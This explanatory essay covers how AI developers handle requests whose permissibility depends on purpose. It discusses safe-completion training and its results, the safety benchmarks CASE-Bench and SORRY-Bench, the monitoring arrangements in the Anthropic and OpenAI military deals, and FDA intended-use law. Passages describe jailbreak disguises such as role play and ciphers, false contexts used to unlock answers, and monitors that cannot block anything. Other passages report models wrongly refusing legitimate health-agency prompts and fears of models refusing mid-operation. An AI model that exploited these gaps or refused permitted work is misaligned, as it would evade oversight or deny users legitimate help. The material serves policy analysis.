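Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Rules make it easier to predict what a model will do when a customer names a forbidden purpose, while a model with better judgement might notice that a customer's story is inconsistent. Under either approach, the model still lacks any facts the customer has left out.

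### How much a stated purpose is worth

How far a model should trust a claim depends on who makes it. Write the odds that a use is permitted as the ratio of permitted to forbidden uses among similar requests. After a customer makes a claim, the odds become

odds after = odds before × P(claim | permitted) / P(claim | forbidden).

Suppose half of the customers who request stress scores have a permitted purpose. Half of those customers say they run a clinic, and only 5% of the others do. The claim raises the odds of a permitted purpose from 1:1 to 10:1, so about 91% of the customers who make it have a permitted purpose. Now suppose the customers with a forbidden purpose learn that the model answers people who make this claim, and half of them start to make it too. The claim then no longer changes the odds, and only half of the customers who make it have a permitted purpose.

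A stated purpose is more reliable when it counts against the person who states it. Few customers other than testers and novelists gain anything by falsely saying that they want scores for appraisals, so a model can usually believe them. It therefore makes sense for a developer to make the model quicker to refuse a request because of a stated bad purpose than to allow one because of a stated good purpose.

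Where access has to depend on a good purpose, OpenAI has moved some of the decision out of the conversation. In August 2026 it introduced two tiers of access for people who defend computer systems, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes them as open to "approved defenders" for explicitly authorised work. A user who only types "I am a security researcher" has not been approved. The model no longer has to guess whether the claim is true, but someone still has to check the applicant, and an approved defender can also have other purposes.

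### Limiting the answer instead of guessing the intent

A developer can also avoid making the model guess a user's purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on the intent it suggested.

The paper uses two versions of a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance to show how badly a model could judge purpose. Both versions ask for the same information, and neither gives a reason. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the version worded like a technical specification but refused the one beginning "Tell me how to light". The model had judged purpose by phrasing, which a user can change in seconds.

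Under the new method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, the model learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. When the full answer would be risky, it gives general guidance without the operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, says why and suggests something else. It first learns these from examples, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them with a reward of

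r = h · s,

where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score can come from doing the task or from offering useful alternatives.

In a hypothetical example, a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. General guidance scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A refusal that refers the user to a licensed professional gets a reward of 0.3, and a bare refusal gets 0. The model learns to give the general guidance without having to decide whether the user is a fireworks technician or a bomber.

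OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Whether a model should answer used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". For example, a model may now describe car thieves' most effective methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. Intent still matters in one case. If the user says outright that he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give anyone else.

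### What the safe-completion tests measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differed in many other ways as well. A separate model graded the answers and classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious.

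In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit acts. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

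Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote what.

| Model | Share of answers rated safe | How often reviewers found it the more helpful of its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

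Helpfulness improved much more than safety, so the main benefit went to users whose requests the older models would have refused.

The grader assigned the label "malicious" from the prompt alone, and the paper says that it leaned towards suspicion. The label therefore describes how a prompt sounded, since nobody knows what its author wanted. The results show that answers to a given kind of wording became less dangerous and more useful, but not that the model got better at telling who was dangerous. The method was designed so that the model wouldn't need to.

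*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on improving safe answers, prompted by evidence that refusals often depend on surface features of a request. Its own method changes what the model offers when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses.

All of this works when the dangerous use needs more detail than the harmless one. A chemistry student and a poisoner may both want an explanation of how a toxin works, but only the poisoner needs the recipe. It doesn't work for the stress score, because a manager writing an unfair appraisal needs no more detail than the airline needs to check a pilot. If the model returned "low", "medium" or "high" instead of 71, the airline would lose some precision, but the manager could use "high" just as easily.

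If the call centre and the clinic send the same prompt, the same answer earns the same reward in both cases, because the helpfulness and safety scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to treat the two callers differently.

Changing the kind of output sometimes works better than changing how detailed it is. The software firm could return one average for a whole team of call-centre agents. That would still show which shifts are hardest, and nobody could use it to appraise a particular person. But an average would be useless to the airline, which needs to know about one pilot on one morning.

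### Tests that change the context and keep the request

The experiments that bear most directly on purpose hold a request fixed and vary the situation around it. Several use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. In *Can LLMs keep a secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, the information itself and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Sending a patient's depression score from a clinic to her doctor for treatment fits the norms of medicine, but sending it to her employer breaks them.

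The theory suits purpose-dependent rules because identical information can belong to different flows. It also shows what a model is usually missing. With the stress score, the model has the information and may have a rough idea of the sender, but it lacks the recipient and the transmission principle, which are facts about the customer's office.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to test judgements of safety. It paired each of 450 requests that look harmful with two contexts, one that makes the request safe and one that makes it unsafe. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large and statistically significant effect on their verdicts. Seven models then judged the same combinations. According to AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, which republishes the results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority most often, at 89%, and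 the open-weight Llama 3 70B reached 86%. GPT-4o agreed least often, at 78%, compared with 81% for its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

Suppose the human majority changed its verdict between the two contexts for a share f of the requests. A judge that ignored context would give the same verdict both times, so for each of those requests it would match the majority in exactly one of the two contexts. Its overall agreement could be at most 1 − f/2, which is 60% if people changed their verdict on 80% of the requests. Even GPT-4o must have used the context if people changed their verdict on more than about 45% of the requests.

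These models date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them in most respects, but their mistakes are still instructive. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches with human judgement in the safe contexts, particularly among commercial models, which led to undesired refusals. Some models had the information that made a request acceptable but didn't give it enough weight. Better training can fix that kind of error, unlike errors that come from missing information.

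CASE-Bench also differs from real use because the researchers wrote the contexts, and within the test the contexts are true. In real use, a customer who invents a clinic can send the model the same words as a customer who runs one. The test measures whether a model draws the right conclusion from a stated situation, which is a necessary skill, but it doesn't include users who lie about their situation.

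CASE-Bench takes its requests from AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench*, an older test that varies the wording of requests but gives no context. *SORRY-Bench* puts 450 unsafe requests to models and rewrites them as role play, in slang or in cipher to see whether the disguise changes the answer. A good model should behave the same way under all these disguises but differently under CASE-Bench's two contexts. This is hard because a false context is also a disguise, so a developer who trains a model to ignore contexts invented to unlock an answer may also train it to ignore true ones.

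Context also affects how evaluators judge a model's answers. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) tested advice on money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for invented users, some more vulnerable than others. Evaluators who saw only the advice rated the same answers as significantly safer than evaluators who knew the user's circumstances. A developer who checks a model's answers without the customer's circumstances may therefore miss harm that is obvious to anyone who knows them. Likewise, a reviewer at the developer who opened a stress-score log and saw a recording and a score of 71 would find nothing wrong.

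Longer inputs may help a model judge purpose because they contain more clues, but a model that handles a short request well may still overlook the one line in a customer's long records that reveals a forbidden purpose. Researchers had barely studied how safely models behave with long texts, so Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built LongSafety, a test that covers seven categories of safety problem across six kinds of task.

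### Which purposes leave a trace

A purpose leaves evidence in the transcript if it changes what the customer has to send or ask for, or what an agent has to do. How long that evidence stays useful depends on how hard it is for the customer to hide.

| Distinction that the rule draws | Possible trace in the transcript | What it costs to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' voices or employees' voices | One speaker answers for the company and the other complains | A lot: the call centre can't score its agents without sending their voices |
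| Tiredness or emotion | The quantity that the customer asks for | A lot: an estimate of tiredness is a different output |
| A clinic's patients or an employer's wellbeing scheme | A doctor's questions, or a nearby patient record | Something: a company nurse can ask the same questions |
| Training or appraisal | The word "appraisal", employee numbers, a quarterly pattern | Almost nothing: the manager deletes the word and matches the scores to names later |
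| A pilot's check before a flight or a later review of his score | None, because nobody sends a new request | Nothing |

A model can do most to enforce the first two distinctions. In a product meant for customers' voices, the developer could train the model to decline to score an employee's voice, and a company using the product could not easily persuade the model to do it anyway. An employee's voice is still only a proxy for an unlawful purpose, though, since the model would also refuse to score employees for their own training, which is lawful.

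Telling a clinic from a workplace scheme is harder, because an interview with a company nurse can sound very much like one with a clinic nurse. Checking the account would help more than reading the transcript more closely.

When a rule treats training and appraisal differently, a model that judges purpose from the transcript will catch managers who don't know the rule but few of those who do. The model can still ask what the scores are for. If the firm keeps the answer, an inspector will have a record of the declared purpose, even if it is false, as well as the log of scores.

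## A test case: limits on military and surveillance use

In early 2026, two AI companies set nearly the same limits on what the US military could do with their models. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should. OpenAI agreed to supply the Department with limits on the same two uses and on high-stakes automated decisions.

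Whether a use breaks these limits depends on its purpose. A model that picks out vehicles in an aerial photograph gives the same answer whether an officer will study the result or a drone will act on it. The two companies used different safeguards to enforce their limits, and the lawsuits that followed made public how Anthropic's worked.

### What Claude had and Claude Gov lacked

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The third is a usage policy.

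The Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Claude Gov has some of the commercial protections, but its live safeguards are much weaker. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block or change anything. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, though it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

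Nobody in the case disputed that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model. Once Anthropic had handed the model to the Department or a contractor, it had no further part in deployment and couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Department test before approving.

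Anthropic therefore could not prevent any use of the model once it was deployed. It could threaten to end the contract, but only if it learned of a breach, and it had no access to the record of risk scores.

A developer without logs has to ask people what its model is doing, and in one case the Department held Anthropic's questions against it. Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January and named the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to that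 use. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for distrusting the company.

### Refused prompts at a health agency

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had the opposite problem in 2025, when the commercial model it was using instead of Claude Gov refused some of its prompts. The court did not record what the prompts were about, but a health agency has ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and its questions may read much like those of someone who wants to spread one.

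Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. This took time, and Anthropic was still calling the issue "almost resolved" in an email during its later contract talks with the Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or disliked the result.

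The fix depended on people who knew who the customer was. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the model got better at telling an epidemiologist from an attacker. OpenAI's access tiers for approved defenders of computer systems similarly establish the customer's identity outside the conversation. However, relaxing a safeguard for a whole agency relaxes it for everyone with a login there, whatever their purpose. Anthropic accepted that drawback on a larger scale with Claude Gov and relied on the contract to enforce the two remaining limits.

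### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February 2026, the day the Department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that other developers had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That fits what the court later found about Claude Gov. OpenAI relied more on controlling the system while it runs.

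| Layer | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models tailored to national security users | No models without safety training |
| Live monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't read, with no power to intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Place of deployment | Systems that Anthropic can't reach after delivery | OpenAI's cloud deployment only |
| Staff | Respond to the Department's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |
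| Contract | Bans both uses | Allows all lawful purposes, with limits that refer to law and Department policy |

OpenAI says this design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. The design does give OpenAI more oversight than Anthropic had. OpenAI can check where its model is running, screen the traffic and adjust a classifier that misses something. Both companies could end a contract after a breach, but Anthropic would have had to learn of the breach from someone else.

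It is less clear how much OpenAI can verify. The announcement includes no error rates for the classifiers, and OpenAI did not say which prompts its cleared staff may read. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But he was a competitor who had just lost the business, and the remarks that the court quotes include no technical argument. Examining each limit separately is a better test, because the same safeguards help enforce one much more than the other.

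### Autonomous weapons and the place where a model runs

OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. Its main argument about weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a model that runs only in the cloud can't power one. A drone that has lost its radio link certainly can't use a model in a data centre. OpenAI can also check that its models stay off edge devices without knowing anybody's motives, much as a hospital can check whether doctors are referring patients to their own practices.

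However, the restriction doesn't cover everything people mean by an autonomous weapon. A drone with a working link could take its instructions from a model in the cloud. A cloud model could also choose targets in advance for a simpler program on the weapon to attack, or write targeting software that later runs without it.

In each of these cases, the rule depends on whether a person decides to fire after seeing the model's output. If the model is an agent connected to the weapon's controls, its commands show that nobody does, and a classifier could block them. If the model sends a list of coordinates to a screen, an officer might study the list for an hour or approve it in two seconds, and the model's log would be the same. Engineers with security clearances who help build the system may know which kind of review it was designed for.

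The contract is weaker than the restriction on where the model runs. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so a change of policy might shrink the ban. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the passage it published, one Department directive is dated 25 January 2023, but the words "Department policy" in the ban itself are undated. Whichever reading is right, keeping the model off the weapon would still rule out some uses.

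Anthropic's reason for its own limit on lethal autonomous warfare had more to do with capability than with purpose. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet do this reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause. Testers can measure reliability, at least in part, and a better model would weaken this reason for the limit. A more capable model would strengthen the case for limiting surveillance, because it makes watching more people cheaper.

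### Surveillance made of ordinary tasks

Mass domestic surveillance consists of tasks such as transcribing a call, matching a name across two lists or summarising somebody's public posts. The same tasks are routine in a background check or a search for a foreign spy, so no type of output is specific to mass surveillance. The tasks become mass surveillance because of how many people they cover, who those people are and why somebody wants the results.

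Suppose 500 analysts each ask a model for 40 short profiles of people a day. No analyst's log would look unusual, but over 250 working days the office would compile 5 million profiles. A model that judges each request on its own could be trained to prevent this only by refusing to write any profiles, including those for lawful background checks. If the analysts all used the same developer's model, a developer that runs its own monitoring, as OpenAI does, could detect the scale by counting profiles across accounts. Anthropic could not have done this with Claude Gov, because it had neither the prompts nor the scores.

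Even the total would not show what the profiles were for. They might describe foreigners, or people who had applied for government jobs and agreed to a background check. Some files state a person's nationality, but a list of phone locations may not. Once a model has turned messy records into tables, ordinary database software can also do the last step of combining them, without passing the search through the model's safeguards.

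A government that already holds large amounts of data needs a model mainly to sort and combine it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT, two American civil liberties groups, describe how broadly the Department and other agencies collect data and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Amodei wrote to the Department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would not be enough.

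One protection in OpenAI's agreement does not require anyone to judge purpose. On 2 March the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Checking which agency an account belongs to can enforce most of this, but it would not catch an office with lawful access that passed its results to an intelligence agency.

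### What "intentionally" leaves out

OpenAI's original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The language added on 2 March is broader because it covers domestic surveillance of US persons, constrained or not, and expressly includes the use of personal data bought from companies. But it is also narrower because it bars only intentional use. The system "shall not be intentionally used" for such surveillance, and a clarifying clause refers to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".

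An analyst might ask a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and get back details on 3,000 Americans. The analyst did not set out to monitor them, so the new clause may not apply. Yet Anthropic wanted a limit partly because it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The original clause might still cover the case, depending on what counts as unconstrained. If somebody kept the records and searched them a year later, the search would be deliberate but might never go through the model.

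The word also affects what OpenAI can prove. A ban on using a system for domestic surveillance is what Tschantz and colleagues call a not-for rule, so OpenAI may be able to clear a user from the log alone but can't prove a breach that way. The 5 million profiles would justify an inquiry, but OpenAI would then need evidence of what the work was for, such as a written order or an employee's account.

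For classified work, the Department holds most of that evidence. OpenAI's cleared staff might see some of it, and they are probably a better source on intent than any classifier, but what they learn depends on what the Department lets them see. OpenAI can independently verify that its model has stayed in the cloud, but not that nobody has intentionally used it for surveillance. OpenAI nevertheless says it is confident that mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen" under the agreement, citing its technical safeguards, existing law and the contract, though that confidence depends partly on trusting the Department.

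### The objection that safeguards can make operations fail

The Department's case against Anthropic was that a supplier able to stop a forbidden use might also stop a permitted one. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas took this concern seriously on appeal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

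The evidence in the California case did not support Michael's account. Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government backed away from its claim of a back door. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Training is the more serious concern, because Anthropic could build a refusal into its next model before delivery and the Department's tests might not find it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Two of the three appeal judges had expressed a similar worry in May. Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

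Testing gives only limited reassurance. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one operational prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of finding no refusal. Testers would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%, and the prompts would have to resemble those that soldiers send in a real operation. But this limit applies to any developer's model, and to accidental refusals as much as planned ones. The court's account of the CDC's refused prompts suggests that those refusals were accidental.

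The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on the customer. It may delay a health agency's work, but during a military operation it may lead to deaths. A refusal rule may therefore be worth having in a model for the public but not in one for the army, even if its error rates are the same. This is an argument for putting purpose limits in a military contract instead of in the model, as Anthropic did. Because its two limits were only in the contract, they could not have interrupted an operation, but they also could not have prevented a breach.

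The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's arrangement. A classifier that OpenAI runs and updates in the cloud could raise a false alarm during a lawful operation, while a delivered copy of Claude Gov stays as it was when the Department tested it. The Department nevertheless accepted OpenAI's terms, which allow all lawful purposes. This suggests that the Department objected less to a supplier's technical ability to interrupt an operation than to a supplier's claim to decide which lawful uses were off limits.

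According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department could handle hard cases differently, by calling them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. This would have made Anthropic a gatekeeper, which must approve a use before it happens and answer for that decision. A person on the phone can ask what an operation is for, which a classifier reading prompts can't do as well. But the answer would come from the officer who wanted the exception, and an operation might not be able to wait. In his memo, Michael called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

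### Two rulings on the supply-chain label

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper hearing.

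The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Department, with Katsas writing the opinion and Rao joining it. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

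Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would block functions the Department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

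Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

The judges were in effect disagreeing about whether the statute itself depends on purpose. The majority's reading is easier to apply because nobody has to establish a supplier's motive. It also covers far more suppliers, because every developer shapes its models through training, and an honest company with published limits can make a model refuse just as a saboteur can.

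The rulings conflict more over the facts than over the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute. On free speech, however, Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential. If the majority is right, a developer could receive the label just for insisting on its limits in private.

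Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Its petition says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

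Anthropic could get the remaining label removed if it wins on rehearing, but the Department still wouldn't have to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin's ruling was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor, and even it leaves the Department free to buy AI from another supplier.

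## How medical regulators decide what a product is for

Since 1952, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, has had a written rule for working out what a product is for. Under the rule, a product's intended use is the use for which the responsible firm objectively intends it, and many of the firm's legal duties follow from that use.

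### What depends on intended use

Whether a product is a drug or device depends first on its intended use. Honey is normally a food, but in 1963 a federal court treated one brand as a drug because of claims that it was a remedy for various diseases. The FDA has no authority over liquid silicone for industrial use, but it does have authority when a clinic operator injects the same liquid to enlarge patients' buttocks. The FDA gives both examples in the preamble to its current rule (Federal Register, 2021).

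Intended use also determines what a firm has to prove before it sells a device. *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a ruling by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, describes the rules. A new device starts in the class with the strictest controls, where the manufacturer must give "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The manufacturer can avoid this slow process through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or the same safety and effectiveness.

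Clearance covers only the use that the firm described. To sell the device for a substantially different use, the firm must notify the FDA again at least 90 days beforehand, with supporting data. Selling it for the new use without clearance is a crime even if nobody meant to deceive, and a felony if somebody did. Doctors may still lawfully use a cleared device for other purposes.

### Evidence of objective intent

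Two almost identical regulations define intended use, section 201.128 of Title 21 for drugs and section 801.4 for devices. Under the device version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from:

- their expressions, such as labels, advertisements and spoken or written statements;
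- the design or composition of the product;
- the circumstances in which they distribute it.

"Objective" here means the intent must show in words or conduct. An internal email counts even if no customer reads it, but private thoughts don't. The First Circuit compares this to contract law, where a person's agreement takes effect only as far as he shows it.

Other evidence of a product's intended use can outweigh what its seller says. One glove manufacturer argued that it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures, but a court found that its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and that the cornstarch on them was a type used only on medical gloves. In another case, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, without labels or advertising. The judge reasoned that buyers could learn all they needed to know from the setting, so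 the lack of a label could even strengthen the case that the sellers intended the gas as a drug.

Each firm in the supply chain is responsible for the use it intends for a product. If a distributor intends a different use from the manufacturer, it must supply the labelling for that use.

### The knowledge clause

Until 2021, the regulations ended with a sentence that seemed to make manufacturers responsible for uses of their devices just because they knew about them. If a manufacturer knew, or had facts that would put it on notice, that people would use its device for a purpose it had not offered the device for, it had to provide "adequate labeling" for that use. *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (Shapiro, 2021) explains why this alarmed device makers. Doctors may lawfully use a device in unapproved ways, and manufacturers often learn that they do. Read literally, the sentence required a manufacturer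 that learned of such a use to get authorisation for labelling it had never wanted, and made its otherwise lawful sales criminal until it got that authorisation.

The FDA said it did not apply the clause that way, and in 2015 it proposed deleting the clause. Some commenters took this to mean that a firm's knowledge would no longer count as evidence at all. To correct them, the FDA kept a version of the clause in its final rule of January 2017. The new wording, published in the Federal Register, required a manufacturer to provide labelling if "the totality of the evidence" established that the manufacturer objectively intended an unapproved use.

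Industry groups petitioned against the new wording within a month. According to the FDA's summary in the Federal Register's *Clarification of When Products Made or Derived From Tobacco Are Regulated* (2017), they argued that the FDA had not given fair notice of the change and that "totality of the evidence" was a new, unsupported legal standard. The FDA postponed the rule to March 2018 and then indefinitely, so the 2017 wording never took effect.

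The rule that did take effect, on 1 September 2021, drops the old clause. It also bars the FDA from concluding that a firm intends an unapproved use of an authorised product "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes “Intended Use” Regulations* (2021) traces this position to a statement the FDA made in a 2009 court case, so the rule formalised an existing policy.

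Two examples from the FDA's 2020 proposal show the difference between knowing about an unapproved use and working to increase it. In the first, a company's sales data might show that many practices treating only children are ordering a drug approved only for adults. Law360's *What to Know About FDA's Intended Use Proposed Rule* reports that this knowledge alone would not create a new intended use. In the second, quoted by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a manufacturer repeatedly visits a provider whose patients fall outside the approved group and delivers large amounts of free samples. The FDA lists this conduct as evidence of intent.

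The limit protects only firms that already lawfully sell their product for at least one medical use, and it covers only use by health care providers. The people selling laughing gas at the concert could not have relied on it.

### Industry's objections and the FDA's replies

The FDA received about 15 comments on its 2020 proposal and made only one small change to the text in response. The broadest objection was that only a firm's promotional claims should count toward a product's intended use. In *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use*, Klasmeier, who had been co-counsel to one of the groups that petitioned in 2017, quotes Rich Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, for this view. Cooper held that a manufacturer's statements create the intended use, so what the manufacturer had in mind doesn't matter. The FDA treats the statements as one kind of evidence among several.

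The FDA replied that the statute says "intended", not "claimed", a point that four Supreme Court justices made in a dissent in 2000. It also argued that a rule based only on claims would be easy to evade. Shops have sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption". In another case, a company sold the active ingredient of a cough medicine for recreational use, and five of its customers died in four months.

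These examples strongly support looking beyond claims when a product has no approved medical use. They are less persuasive about an approved drug, where a doctor who knows what the drug is decides whether to prescribe it. In 2002, a federal court struck down an FDA rule that relied on doctors' common practice to require companies to study certain adult drugs in children. According to Klasmeier, the judge warned that the FDA's reasoning would let it regulate every off-label use that a manufacturer knew to be common.

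Some commenters wanted the FDA to remove the word "solely" so that a firm's knowledge of doctors' prescribing would never count against it. The FDA refused, so this knowledge can still support other evidence against the firm.

Others objected to treating a product's design as evidence of what it is for, and warned that manufacturers would stop making products with several possible uses. The FDA replied that it had long considered design without holding back progress, and gave a software example. A firm may build a locked function into a device, and the FDA might not review that function when it clears the rest. The firm must get any authorisation the function needs before unlocking it.

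Shapiro raises the harder problem that the FDA could clear a device's design and later use the same design as evidence of a new intended use. This could happen because the statute makes the FDA judge intended use from the proposed label when it decides whether to clear a device through the 510(k) route. A commenter asked the FDA to rule out finding a new intended use from design alone, but the FDA replied only that it examines all relevant evidence.

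Commenters also argued that the rule punishes truthful speech and is too vague to give fair warning. The FDA replied that courts often use people's words as evidence of their intent. On vagueness, it said that the law does not require "meticulous specificity" and that manufacturers had understood the rule for nearly seventy years. Two executives raised both objections before the First Circuit after a jury convicted them.

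### A balloon with the wrong holes

William Facteau was chief executive of Acclarent, which made devices for ear, nose and throat surgeons, and Patrick Fabian ran its sales. In January 2006 Facteau and other officers approved a project to treat inflamed sinuses behind the nose. The specification called for a device that would deliver Kenalog-40, a steroid, for 14 days. The project produced the Relieva Stratus, a small balloon with many tiny pores. A surgeon places the balloon in the sinus and fills it through a tube.

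Acclarent planned to get Stratus cleared for an easier use first. It told the FDA that the device would hold the sinus open after surgery and keep it moist with saline, and the FDA cleared it for that use in September 2006. In 2007 Acclarent asked to add "other therapeutic agent" to the instructions. The FDA refused and said the change would need a new submission. Acclarent never made one because it never completed a clinical study to support the change. One study stopped when the FDA found that it put patients at significant risk. A second stopped after reports of harm, when the company was already selling Stratus.

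The evidence at trial came from almost every stage of the product's life:

- **Design.** Acclarent had matched the pores to the thickness of Kenalog. Saline is much thinner and ran straight out.
- **Planning.** A company committee approved a plan to market Stratus for delivering the steroid, while recognising that it lacked clearance for this.
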